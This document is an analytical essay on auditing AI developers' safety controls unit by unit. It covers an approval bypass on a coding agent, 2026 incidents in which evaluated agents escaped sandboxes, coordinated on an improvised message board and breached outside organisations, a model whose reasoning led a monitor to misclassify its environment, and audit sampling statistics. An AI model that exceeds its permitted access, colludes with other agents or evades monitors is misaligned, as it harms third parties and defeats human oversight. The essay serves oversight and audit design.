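All 31 sampled changes requested by engineers had an approval. The other nine came from the nightly job. Eight of those had no approval, and the ninth, which had one, dated from before 14 March. Since the repository can list every change by the nightly job's account, the auditors stop sampling and check all 250. People had approved the 38 changes made before 14 March and none of the 212 made afterwards.

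The auditors trace the change in permissions to an outage on 14 March, when no reviewers were available and the team lead asked the login team for a temporary bypass. The vice-president of engineering tells the auditors that a person reviews everything the agent writes. The team lead remembers the bypass but thought it had expired. Two maintainers assumed the security department had made it permanent.

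Finally, with the agreement of the head of security, the auditors use the nightly account to open a decoy password file. Nobody responds for six days, until an engineer notices the entry while looking for something else. The auditors now have enough for several findings. They write up the missing approvals like this:

| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Rule | A person must approve every change an agent makes to production code before it is final. |
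| What happened | From 14 March to 31 May, the nightly job merged 212 changes without approval. |
| Cause | The login team granted a bypass during an outage. Its system doesn't set an end date for bypasses, and nobody checked whether this one was still necessary. |
| Possible harm | A mistake by the agent, or hidden instructions in a file it read, could have altered production code without anyone seeing the change. |
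| Repairs and owners | The team lead removes the bypass within two working days and has someone outside the team review the 212 changes within 30 days. The head of the login team sets end dates for all bypasses within 60 days. |
| Scope | This finding covers the agent's daytime and nightly use from 1 March to 31 May. The auditors didn't examine other agents, or check whether the 212 changes caused harm. |

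The DSA rules similarly require recommendations to address specific problems and explain their impact (EUR-Lex). Before issuing the finding, the auditors would let the team correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as long as the company can't put undue pressure on the conclusions. If the team pointed out that 12 of the changes affected only test code, for example, the auditors would check this and amend the figure. After the repair, they would try to merge a harmless change through the nightly account to confirm that the system blocks it.

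A policy review would probably have been favourable, since the approval rule was clear and the engineers followed it during the day. The auditors found the problem by looking for other accounts and checking what those accounts had done.

### Shared systems, small teams and interactions

The example also shows a weakness of auditing by unit, because part of the cause was outside the unit. The login team had granted the bypass, and its system allowed bypasses that never expired. Many safety controls depend on similar shared infrastructure, such as log storage, classifiers and the servers that hold the model weights. If every audit leaves shared systems out as another team's responsibility, auditors may never examine them.

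Defenders can reply that a shared system is itself a unit to audit, with an owner and users. Auditors would examine the login system once, then check how the team uses it in each deployment. Audits of outsourced computing services often divide the work in a similar way. The auditor of a data centre reports on the provider's controls and lists those that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. Auditing shared systems once would also avoid the duplication at Google, where one late report seems to have counted against three services.

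This answers the objection as long as someone lists the shared systems and keeps the list current. The auditors of the coding agent contributed to that list by recording the agent's dependencies. They could also report the problem with bypasses to whoever audits the login system, who would find out how many other teams have a bypass.

Small teams are harder to audit without identifying people. Only six people maintain the agent, and everybody in the department knows who leads them, so a finding about the bypass identifies the leader even if the auditors leave out the name. People who expect to be identified may say less in interviews. They may also start asking for permission by phone, which leaves the auditors with fewer records.

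Auditors can reduce the risk by writing about the control and why it failed, keeping interview notes away from managers, and combining survey results from several small teams. The wording in the example helps because it explains that the system allowed a temporary bypass to become permanent. But anonymity protects people's opinions better than their recorded actions, since the access record names the person who requested the bypass. A finding must also be specific enough for the team to fix the problem, which makes the team identifiable. In very small teams, auditors should therefore rely more on records and less on surveys.

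Brundage and colleagues warn that separate audits can also miss dangers that arise between units. Auditors can't simply test every combination, because a company with 40 deployments has 780 possible pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

Following an incident through every team catches some of these problems, such as the filter that engineers fixed in one product but left broken in another. Auditors can also examine the riskiest connections, such as the point where an agent's code enters the system that trains the next model. They would need to know that these connections exist, and can start looking for them in the list of dependencies from each audit.

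Auditing team by team is harder when the only connection between the teams is a person outside the company. An attacker could split a harmful project between the consumer app and the API, using a different account for each. Both monitoring teams might do their jobs well and see only harmless requests. The company could set up a team to compare activity across products, and auditors could then audit that team too. Until it does, auditors who visit the two existing teams may find no problems in either.

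## How much safety practice varies inside one company

All four positions depend on how much safety practice differs between teams at the same developer. A company-wide average can hide these differences. Suppose two developers each have 30 teams that get equal numbers of alerts, and both require somebody to review every alert within an hour. At the first, each team meets the deadline for about 92% of its alerts. At the second, 27 teams always meet it and three meet it only 20% of the time, which also averages 92%. An audit of any one team would give a fair picture of the first developer, but an auditor who picked one team at random at the second would have a 90% chance of missing the problem.

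No published study seems to have compared safety practices within a frontier developer. The closest substitute is a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In 2026, both companies explained which safeguards had been missing and often where else in the company those safeguards had been in use.

The incidents are limited evidence of how much practice varies. They came to light because they were serious, so they don't include teams that skip reviews without consequences. The companies also wrote most of the accounts themselves, and a company may find it less embarrassing to blame one test environment than the whole organisation.

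### OpenAI's cyber evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

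The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because they would have prevented the evaluations from measuring what the models could do. But a monitoring program can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without stopping the agent from attempting the task. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it didn't monitor these evaluations.

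OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors it had in July would have done.

OpenAI also tested how much its product safeguards would have helped. It measured how often a model working on ExploitGym tried to compromise infrastructure, first with the simple instructions used for research models and then with the instructions and supporting software from its products. The product setup could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report on the incident, and they compare two configurations rather than two teams. But they suggest how badly an auditor who examined only the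 product could misjudge the evaluation.

The choice of model also mattered. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, took part without its usual filters. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model used material the earlier agents had left to regain control of an internal system. Several models caused problems in the same environment, which suggests that testing each model separately would have missed part of the cause.

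Problems were also concentrated in one part of the evaluation. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An auditor who treated ExploitGym as a single unit and read transcripts mainly from the solvable tasks might have seen little wrong.

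### Warnings that stayed with one team

The evaluation ran in sandboxes but shared some infrastructure with the rest of OpenAI. Agents got software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted for its researchers, and many research workloads used the same login for it. Some workloads were allowed limited browsing, and others were allowed none. An auditor could have confirmed that one workload's internet access was off without noticing that the package service offered a way around the restriction.

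Agents in earlier training runs had already used the service to leave notes for each other. OpenAI describes several occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
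- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had knocked the service out, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and later rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **19 July:** Another alert prompted an investigation, and a day later OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

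Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

Teams differed in what they knew as well as in which safeguards they used. An auditor who interviewed the team from late May would have heard about the message board, but the leaders of the July response might honestly have said they knew of no such board. OpenAI also had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it has since had to specify more clearly which teams must respond and who can stop a run. An auditor who confirmed that the plan existed would have learned little about whether the May warning would reach the people who needed it.

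Outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's account of where its safeguards were missing. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. METR says its review did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR confirmed a lot about how the agents behaved, but it didn't compare monitoring in this evaluation with monitoring elsewhere in the company.

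### Anthropic's company-wide security drive

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside contractor. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

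Neither company had noticed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that someone should have checked the connections before the tests began, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have revealed it sooner.

Some of these incidents happened during a large effort to improve security throughout Anthropic. In early April, the company had begun moving people into security work, including about 150 product engineers who switched to security, reliability and privacy. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

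An auditor who checked each team against its criteria could have made the same mistake, because the list might have left out an evaluation run on a contractor's computers.

Those criteria are also the closest thing to public data on how teams compare inside a frontier developer. Anthropic hasn't said how many teams there were, what each had to do or which took longest, and "most" could mean 55% of them or 95%. The company probably has at least a rough record of when each team finished. If it published how many teams had met each criterion by a given date, outsiders could begin to measure the variation.

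A figure from Anthropic's training work also lacks a breakdown by team. Models practise tasks in training environments, which include the tools for each task and a way to score the result. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it used for its production models for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat. This is a useful measure of how common the defects were, but it doesn't show whether every team produced a few bad environments or a few teams produced most of them.

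Some problems came from the systems the environments ran on. Anthropic accidentally trained models on their chains of thought in a fraction of runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software behind its production environments. An auditor who examined one team's tasks might have found nothing wrong with them.

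### A search of 481 million transcripts

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They came from cyber and other evaluations, training environments and several other sources. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

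All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same contractor. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* identifies it as Irregular. In the January case, the model made its own task impossible and tried eight times to quit before it looked for another way to finish.

This search is the best evidence from any of the incidents that a weakness was local. Anthropic looked for the same failure in many other parts of the company and didn't find it. The result applies only to serious incidents in which a model reached the internet, and the search wouldn't reveal a team that ignored alerts or gave an agent too many permissions. Anthropic also carried out the search itself and used its own model as a reviewer.

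METR has an agreement to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and employees, but doesn't appear to have published its findings. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about the company's use of AI to speed up its research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation.

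Less serious problems were more widespread. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found that models had made use of misconfigurations in various sandboxes, although none of these cases led to a breach of outside systems. The contractor's tests may have been an extreme case of a common weakness. Counting only the breaches would underestimate how often Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured.

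Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much credit it deserves for finding the incidents. The company calls its review proactive, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the letter suggests that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents.

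The January incident strengthens that criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months. When METR assessed Anthropic and three other developers in February and March, Anthropic itself didn't know about the incident.

### Chats without a biological-weapons filter

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The classifiers didn't run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million in the headline counts unfiltered chats, most of which probably had nothing to do with weapons.

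The gap was open when Anthropic wrote the February edition of its risk report, which assessed risks across the company. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next edition, explains that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap yet. After disclosing it, Anthropic revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk no worse than low.

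A local failure had therefore made a company-wide conclusion too favourable. The February report was a self-assessment. An independent auditor might have caught the mistake, but would have needed to ask about contractors, because the classifiers could have worked properly in tests of the public products.

### One contractor, several developers

Irregular worked for more than one developer. It writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue that one of them had reported on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's announcement. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says it fixed it before that announcement.

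Anthropic's account is harder to reconcile with a single scenario, because it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The companies may be using the word "scenario" differently. An auditor would still need to find out whether there was one scenario or several, because a mistake in one exercise needs a smaller fix than a mistake in how the contractor sets up its exercises generally.

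The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the pattern as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The outlet had earlier reported three breaches at three developers that shared a contractor, and it also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. A weakness can evidently be local to each developer and still affect several of them. Three auditors working for three companies might each report a small, isolated lapse, while one audit of the contractor could reveal that the lapses had the same cause.

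| Weakness | Where the company had better protection | How far the weakness reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't monitor models' reasoning in the July cyber evaluations | Many training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Part of OpenAI's research work; the exact extent isn't public |
| Agents could misuse OpenAI's package service | Production systems had additional safeguards | Many research workloads that used the same service |
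| Anthropic and Irregular left an internet connection open | A review of Anthropic's internal sandboxes found no escapes, but did find misconfigurations | Local within Anthropic, but shared with other Irregular customers |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on contractor chats | Models deployed with the classifiers | One channel, for 11 months |

Not everything the incidents had in common was due to the contractor. OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own infrastructure by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, while Claude found a connection that was already open. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

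In all these tests, the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both monitored their internal coding agents more closely than their evaluations. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, but the similarity suggests the differences in safety practice inside a developer aren't random. Auditors can look for a neglected type of work more easily than for a careless team that could be anywhere in the company.

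### Weaknesses that follow the model

When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents, it called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. For example, Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

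Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that nobody could solve without going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real-world behaviour, and considers such actions unlikely in ordinary use.

A model with a tendency like this has it in every deployment, though local settings affect whether it leads to harm. An audit of Mythos 5 might have found the recklessness, though Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal anything this severe. An audit of Irregular's test environment could have found the open connection without showing what the model would do with it. The incidents required both the recklessness and the open connection, which is a reason to audit models as well as deployments.

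Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the safeguards in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

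That last result complicates the case for making every team use the same safeguards. If all of a company's teams relied on that monitor, they would all have the same blind spot, even though an auditor would find their practice consistent.

### How sharing systems affects variation

Teams at an AI developer may share model weights, software, login systems and computing clusters, so a fault in one of these can affect people who have never worked together. This makes them unlike a manufacturer's separate factories, where a broken valve in one doesn't weaken the valves in another. In OpenAI's case, agents from different tasks could even use a shared service to cooperate.

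Sharing infrastructure can also make practice more uniform. If the computing cluster blocks all outgoing connections by default, as Anthropic's clusters now do, teams don't have to remember to block them. Practice is more likely to vary where someone has to apply a safeguard separately to each channel or type of work, as with the contractor chats and the unmonitored evaluations.

Both developers are trying to leave fewer safeguards to individual teams. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also setting a common minimum for security monitoring across its research environments. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends. It has also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced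 cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, such as checking that a sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself.

If these changes work, practice at both companies will eventually vary less than it did in July 2026, though it could vary more for a while. In late August, some of OpenAI's research workloads were restarting under the new controls while others still needed upgrades. Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most but not all other internal uses of frontier agents, and was still developing practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

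OpenAI's rule also applies only to models above a certain capability level. An agent that runs on a weaker model is exempt for now, however broad its permissions, although OpenAI aims eventually to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools.

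## Whether a sample of units will find the weak one

Auditors who can examine only some of a developer's units will find a weak one only if they choose it. In early July 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have examined many well-monitored training runs and coding agents without reaching the cyber evaluations, which nobody was monitoring. An invented developer illustrates the odds of missing a weak unit. It has 40 deployment units, two of them weak. One might be an agent whose logs nobody reads, and the other a test environment with an open internet connection. The auditors have a list of all 40 but don't know which two are weak. Unless stated otherwise, the example assumes that they would recognise the weakness in any unit they examined.

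The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, defines sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a group to evaluate some characteristic of the group. By that definition, auditors who examine one agent because it looks dangerous are sampling if they use the result to draw a conclusion about the other 39 units, but not if they report only on that agent.

### Every unit, or a random few

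If the auditors examine all 40 units, they can't miss a weak one through bad luck in the selection, but they can still fail to recognise it. An earlier version of the PCAOB standard separated these two problems. Under that version, evaluating a sample concerned whether it contained a proportionate share of the existing errors, not how the auditor treated them. If auditors recognised only 80% of the weaknesses they encountered, they would miss both weak units 4% of the time even when they examined all 40.

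Checking every unit is practical when a program can run the check, such as comparing live settings with the company standard. Interviews and repeated tests take much longer to do in 40 units, so auditors are more likely to do them in only a sample.

In a simple random sample, every possible combination of units is equally likely. The auditors number the units and let a random number generator choose. If they draw *n* units, the chance of missing both weak ones is:

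C(38, *n*) / C(40, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top line counts the samples that contain only sound units, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. For seven units, the formula simplifies to (33 × 32) / (40 × 39), or about 68%.

| Units examined | Chance of missing both weak units | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
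| 7 | 68% | 32% |
| 12 | 48% | 52% |
| 20 | 24% | 76% |
| 31 | 5% | 95% |

Auditors would therefore have to examine more than three-quarters of the company to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two weak units. A random sample of seven units would include both less than 3% of the time, although auditors who found one would presumably look for others with the same fault.

If the auditors examine seven of the 40 units at random and find nothing wrong, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 12 of the 40 are weak. With 13 weak units, the chance of drawing seven sound ones would be just under 5%. The auditors can therefore say with some confidence that most units are sound, but they have little basis for saying that all of them are.

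### The square-root rule for organisations with many sites

Firms that certify organisations against standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, have long had to decide how many bank branches or franchise stores to visit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023) set the minimum for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, so a certifier would visit at least seven of 40 sites.

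Annual follow-up audits must cover 0.6 times the square root of the number of sites, which is four sites out of 40. Recertification, normally in the third year, must again cover seven, or six if the organisation's system has worked well. At least a quarter of each sample must be random. Certifiers choose the rest to make the sites as varied as possible, taking account of complaints, earlier audit results, recent changes and differences in size.

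IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026, but the rule remains in force. UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists a replacement from the Global Accreditation Cooperation with "no substantive change to text" (UKAS, 2026).

The rule has no set confidence level. IAF describes its aim as adequate confidence across all the listed sites at a practical cost, but the confidence a square-root sample provides depends heavily on the size of the organisation. In IAF's own example, a certifier visits 42 of 1,700 local branches. If 5% of the branches were weak, a random sample of 42 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If 5% of the developer's 40 units were weak, a random sample of seven would include at least one only 32% of the time. The rule is least effective when there are few units, and AI developers may have dozens of deployment units rather than thousands.

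Repeated audits help somewhat. A first audit and two annual follow-ups would cover 15 units if the certifier never visited the same one twice, which raises the chance of finding a weak unit to 62%. But the three audits take about two years, and the estimate assumes the same two units stay weak throughout. Many units would have changed before the second follow-up at a developer that replaces its models every few months.

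IAF also restricts who can use the rule. The organisation must have a single management system, meaning one set of policies and processes for the work that the certificate covers. A central function must control that system and be able to order corrections at any site. The organisation's internal audits must cover every site. The certifier may sample only among sites that do very similar work. If the sites differ too much, the certifier must visit all of them at the first audit and at recertification, and 30% of them in each year in between.

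A consumer app and an internal coding agent don't do very similar work, so most developers couldn't treat all their deployments as one group. Suppose 25 of the 40 units are coding agents built on the same platform, while the other 15 are all different. The certifier would examine all 15 and five of the 25 agents, 20 in total. It could miss both weak units only if both were agents, and it would still have a 37% chance of including at least one of them. Seven units would be enough under the rule only if all 40 were alike.

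The rule is also based on the number of sites, but an AI developer's practices are more likely to vary between deployments. IAF accepts virtual sites, where people work together online from different locations, but treats each one as a single site when calculating audit time. A developer with one office and a shared cloud environment could have very few sites and dozens of deployments. An auditor who applied the square root to deployments would be using the rule for a purpose IAF didn't write it for.

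Its treatment of failures is also worth borrowing. When a certifier finds a failing at one site, the organisation must investigate whether other sites have it. The certifier then enlarges the sample, or samples more often, until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control. A major failing at any site blocks the whole organisation's certificate until the failing is corrected, and the organisation can't avoid this by dropping the site from the audit.

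Certifiers also have to examine the sites they select. European Accreditation (2024), an association of accreditation bodies, ruled that a certifier may not visit only one of three sampled sites and instead meet representatives of the other two at the central office. An auditor who interviewed three team leads at headquarters but opened only one team's logs would be doing much the same thing.

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), has a clause on multi-site sampling but doesn't appear to add a special rule for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, lists the extra requirements for AI alongside the general ones and has none under multi-site sampling. The general clause requires certifiers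 to document their reasoning for each sampling plan, and a note adds that sampling isn't appropriate where sites carry out different activities.

### Looking harder where the risk seems higher

Auditors usually know something about the units before they choose, and they can use it to draw a stratified sample, which means dividing the units into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose eight of the 40 units combine capable models with wide permissions, so the auditors place them in a high-risk group. They examine four of those eight and three of the other 32, picked at random from each group, so the total is still seven.

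| Where the two weak units are | Seven drawn from all 40 | Four high-risk units and three others |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the high-risk group | 32% | 79% |
| One in each group | 32% | 55% |
| Both outside the high-risk group | 32% | 18% |

The percentages are the chances of finding at least one weak unit. If the risk ratings are good, grouping more than doubles the chances for the same amount of work. But if the weak units are where nobody expected them, the auditors would have had a better chance by ignoring the ratings.

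If weaknesses were scattered among the 40 units regardless of their ratings, any way of choosing seven units would have the same 32% chance of finding a weak one. Grouping units by rating lowers that chance only if weak units tend to be in the low-risk group. That could easily happen, since staff may neglect a unit because everyone considers it low-risk.

How auditors group the units therefore matters a lot. Sorting them by number of users would have put the unmonitored cyber evaluations near the bottom of OpenAI's list. Those evaluations would have ranked much higher if auditors had asked where teams had turned safeguards off or had to add them by hand. With the same questions, auditors would have picked out Anthropic's contractor chats, which went without a biological-weapons filter for 11 months. This is easier to see in hindsight, but auditors could reasonably ask both how much damage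 a unit could do and how easily a control could be missing there.

Auditors who have a separate risk score for each unit can weight the draw instead of forming groups. For example, they could make each of the eight high-risk units four times as likely to be selected as any other unit. With seven selections, a high-risk unit would have about a 44% chance of being audited and any other unit about 11%. Any unit could be selected, and the auditors would know each unit's chance, so they could correct for the weighting when estimating how common a weakness was.

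Auditors can also choose the units themselves. An auditor who has heard from an engineer that nobody reads an agent's logs should examine that agent, even if a random sample leaves it out. Auditing standards have long allowed this kind of judgement. An earlier version of the PCAOB standard accepted both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and required professional judgement in both.

The disadvantage of nonstatistical sampling is that nobody can calculate the chance of missing something. Christensen, Elder and Glover, in *Current Issues in Auditing*, divide sampling into deciding the sample size, selecting the items and evaluating the results. A sample is nonstatistical if any of these steps departs from statistical theory. Picking items haphazardly makes a sample nonstatistical, even if the auditor has no preference in mind.

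How the units were chosen matters much more for favourable results than for unfavourable ones. If auditors find that an agent can change production code without approval, the weakness is real no matter why they looked there. If they choose seven units by judgement and find nothing, they can't conclude that no more than 12 of the 40 are weak, because that conclusion depends on a random draw. The assumption behind an AAL-2 audit, that the sampled areas resemble the rest, also depends on one. Auditors can select some units by judgement and others at random, as IAF requires, but they should keep the two sets of results separate.

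### Taking records from the chosen units

Auditors often sample in two stages. They first select units, then select records within each one, such as flagged conversations or changes an agent made to the company's code.

Suppose the developer requires a person to approve every change that an agent makes to production code. The auditors combine the records of all such changes from across the company, draw 59 at random, and find that all 59 were approved. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the changes went through without approval. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 59 approved changes would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

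Suppose that one unit makes 2% of the changes and half of its changes have no approval, while every other unit always follows the rule. The failure rate across the company is 1%. The auditors' claim is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about that unit. A pooled test of 59 records shows no failure about 55% of the time, and in 30% of tests the sample contains no record from the weak unit.

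If the auditors took five records from that unit, they would see at least one failure about 97% of the time. A small test of that unit is therefore far better at revealing its weakness than a much larger test spread across the company.

Pooling can also make a weak unit's failure look like an isolated mistake, such as one missing approval in 59 records. Sorting the records by unit might show that the failed record was the only one drawn from its unit, which would give the auditors a reason to sample more from that unit. Ernst & Young reported identical figures for three Google services, which suggests a pooled sample. If so, a reader can't tell whether both faulty notices came from the same service.

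The auditors don't know in advance which unit is weak, so they have to decide how to spread their effort:

| Method | Records examined | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Five records from each of seven random units | 35 | 17% |
| One record from each of the 40 units | 40 | 50% |
| A pooled random sample | 59 | 45% |
| Two records from each unit | 80 | 75% |
| Five records from each unit | 200 | 97% |

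When all the records are in one system, it makes sense to take a few from every unit. Auditing only seven units does badly because the auditors have only a 17.5% chance of choosing the weak one. Auditing seven makes more sense when each unit keeps its own records, or when the auditors also need to interview the staff and watch them work.

Testing five records per unit is enough only for a control that fails often. If the weak unit skipped approval for one change in ten, the auditors would have a 41% chance of finding a skipped approval in five records. For a 95% chance, they would need to test 29 records per unit, or 1,160 across all units.

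### When 60 records count as 16

Records from the same unit tend to resemble each other. If a team has switched off an approval check, its records will probably all fail, and auditors will learn little from the tenth that they didn't learn from the first nine. Ten records from each of six units therefore contain less information about the company than 60 records drawn at random from all of its units.

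Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of records from each unit, and *r* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike records from the same unit are. It is zero if they are no more alike than records from different units, and one if every record in a unit gives the same result. With ten records from each unit and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 60 records give about as much information as 60 / 3.7 ≈ 16 independent ones.

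Finding no failures in 60 independent records would support a failure rate under 5%, while finding none in 16 supports only a rate under about 17%. The conversion is rough because the design effect describes the precision of an average and works less well when failures are rare. Even so, auditors who ignored the design effect would claim much more confidence than they had.

The remedy is to visit more units and take fewer records from each:

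| How the auditors collect 60 records | Design effect | Equivalent independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from each of 6 units | 3.7 | 16 |
| 5 from each of 12 units | 2.2 | 27 |
| 2 from each of 30 units | 1.3 | 46 |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. No developer seems to have published the figures needed to calculate *r* for its safety controls. If all the units used one automatic approval check that none of them could alter, *r* might be close to zero, and it would hardly matter which units the records came from. In the example where one unit skips half its approvals and the rest skip none, *r* is about 0.5. Auditors could estimate *r* from their first audit and use the result to plan the next, though an estimate from six units would be very uncertain.

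### Failures too rare for a sample

Some failures are so serious that a rate of 5%, or even 1%, would be unacceptable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety measures in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were 0.01%, a random sample of 59 completions would have about a 0.6% chance of including a failure. Auditors would need to check roughly 30,000 completions without finding a failure to support the claim that the rate was below 0.01%. Even then, a developer whose agents took ten million actions a month could have almost 1,000 failures a month.

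The breaches Anthropic discovered were even rarer. If each of the four incidents had appeared in only one of its 481 million transcripts, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

When software can detect some trace of the failure, auditors can scan every transcript, as Anthropic did. They should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the scan didn't flag. The sample would show whether the scan regularly missed obvious cases, but it probably wouldn't catch a single missed incident among millions of transcripts.

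A search also depends on someone knowing what to look for. A test like the decoy password can reveal failures nobody has seen yet, such as a broken alert that might take years to show up in ordinary records.

Severity should also affect which units are in the sample. If a single failure in a unit could let someone steal the model weights, the auditors shouldn't leave its selection to chance. They can examine the few units of this kind every time and sample from the rest. In the 40-unit example, the auditors might examine three such units every year and draw four from the other 37.

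### Samples that the company can predict

All these calculations assume that a unit is in the same condition whether or not the auditors choose it. A company that can guess the sample can prepare those units and leave the others alone.

IAF requires certifiers to tell the organisation which sites they have selected, with enough time to prepare, though the notice can be fairly short. It also publishes the factors certifiers should consider when choosing sites, such as complaints and recent changes. Only two of the seven selected sites have to be chosen at random. If a developer guessed the other five correctly and both weak units were elsewhere, the two random selections would include one of them only 11% of the time.

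Rotation can also let a weak unit escape notice. Where sites are too different to sample, certifiers normally visit different ones in the second follow-up than in the first. A team that has just been visited can therefore expect no visit the following year. Auditors could avoid this by keeping recently examined units in the draw.

Brundage and colleagues want the criteria for frontier AI audits to be protected against gaming, and the sample needs similar protection. Auditors can wait to select the remaining units until they have finished at headquarters, as IAF allows, and they can ask for records from before the announcement. A team can hold a careful review meeting on the day of the visit, but it would have to falsify the code repository's history to show past approvals that nobody gave.

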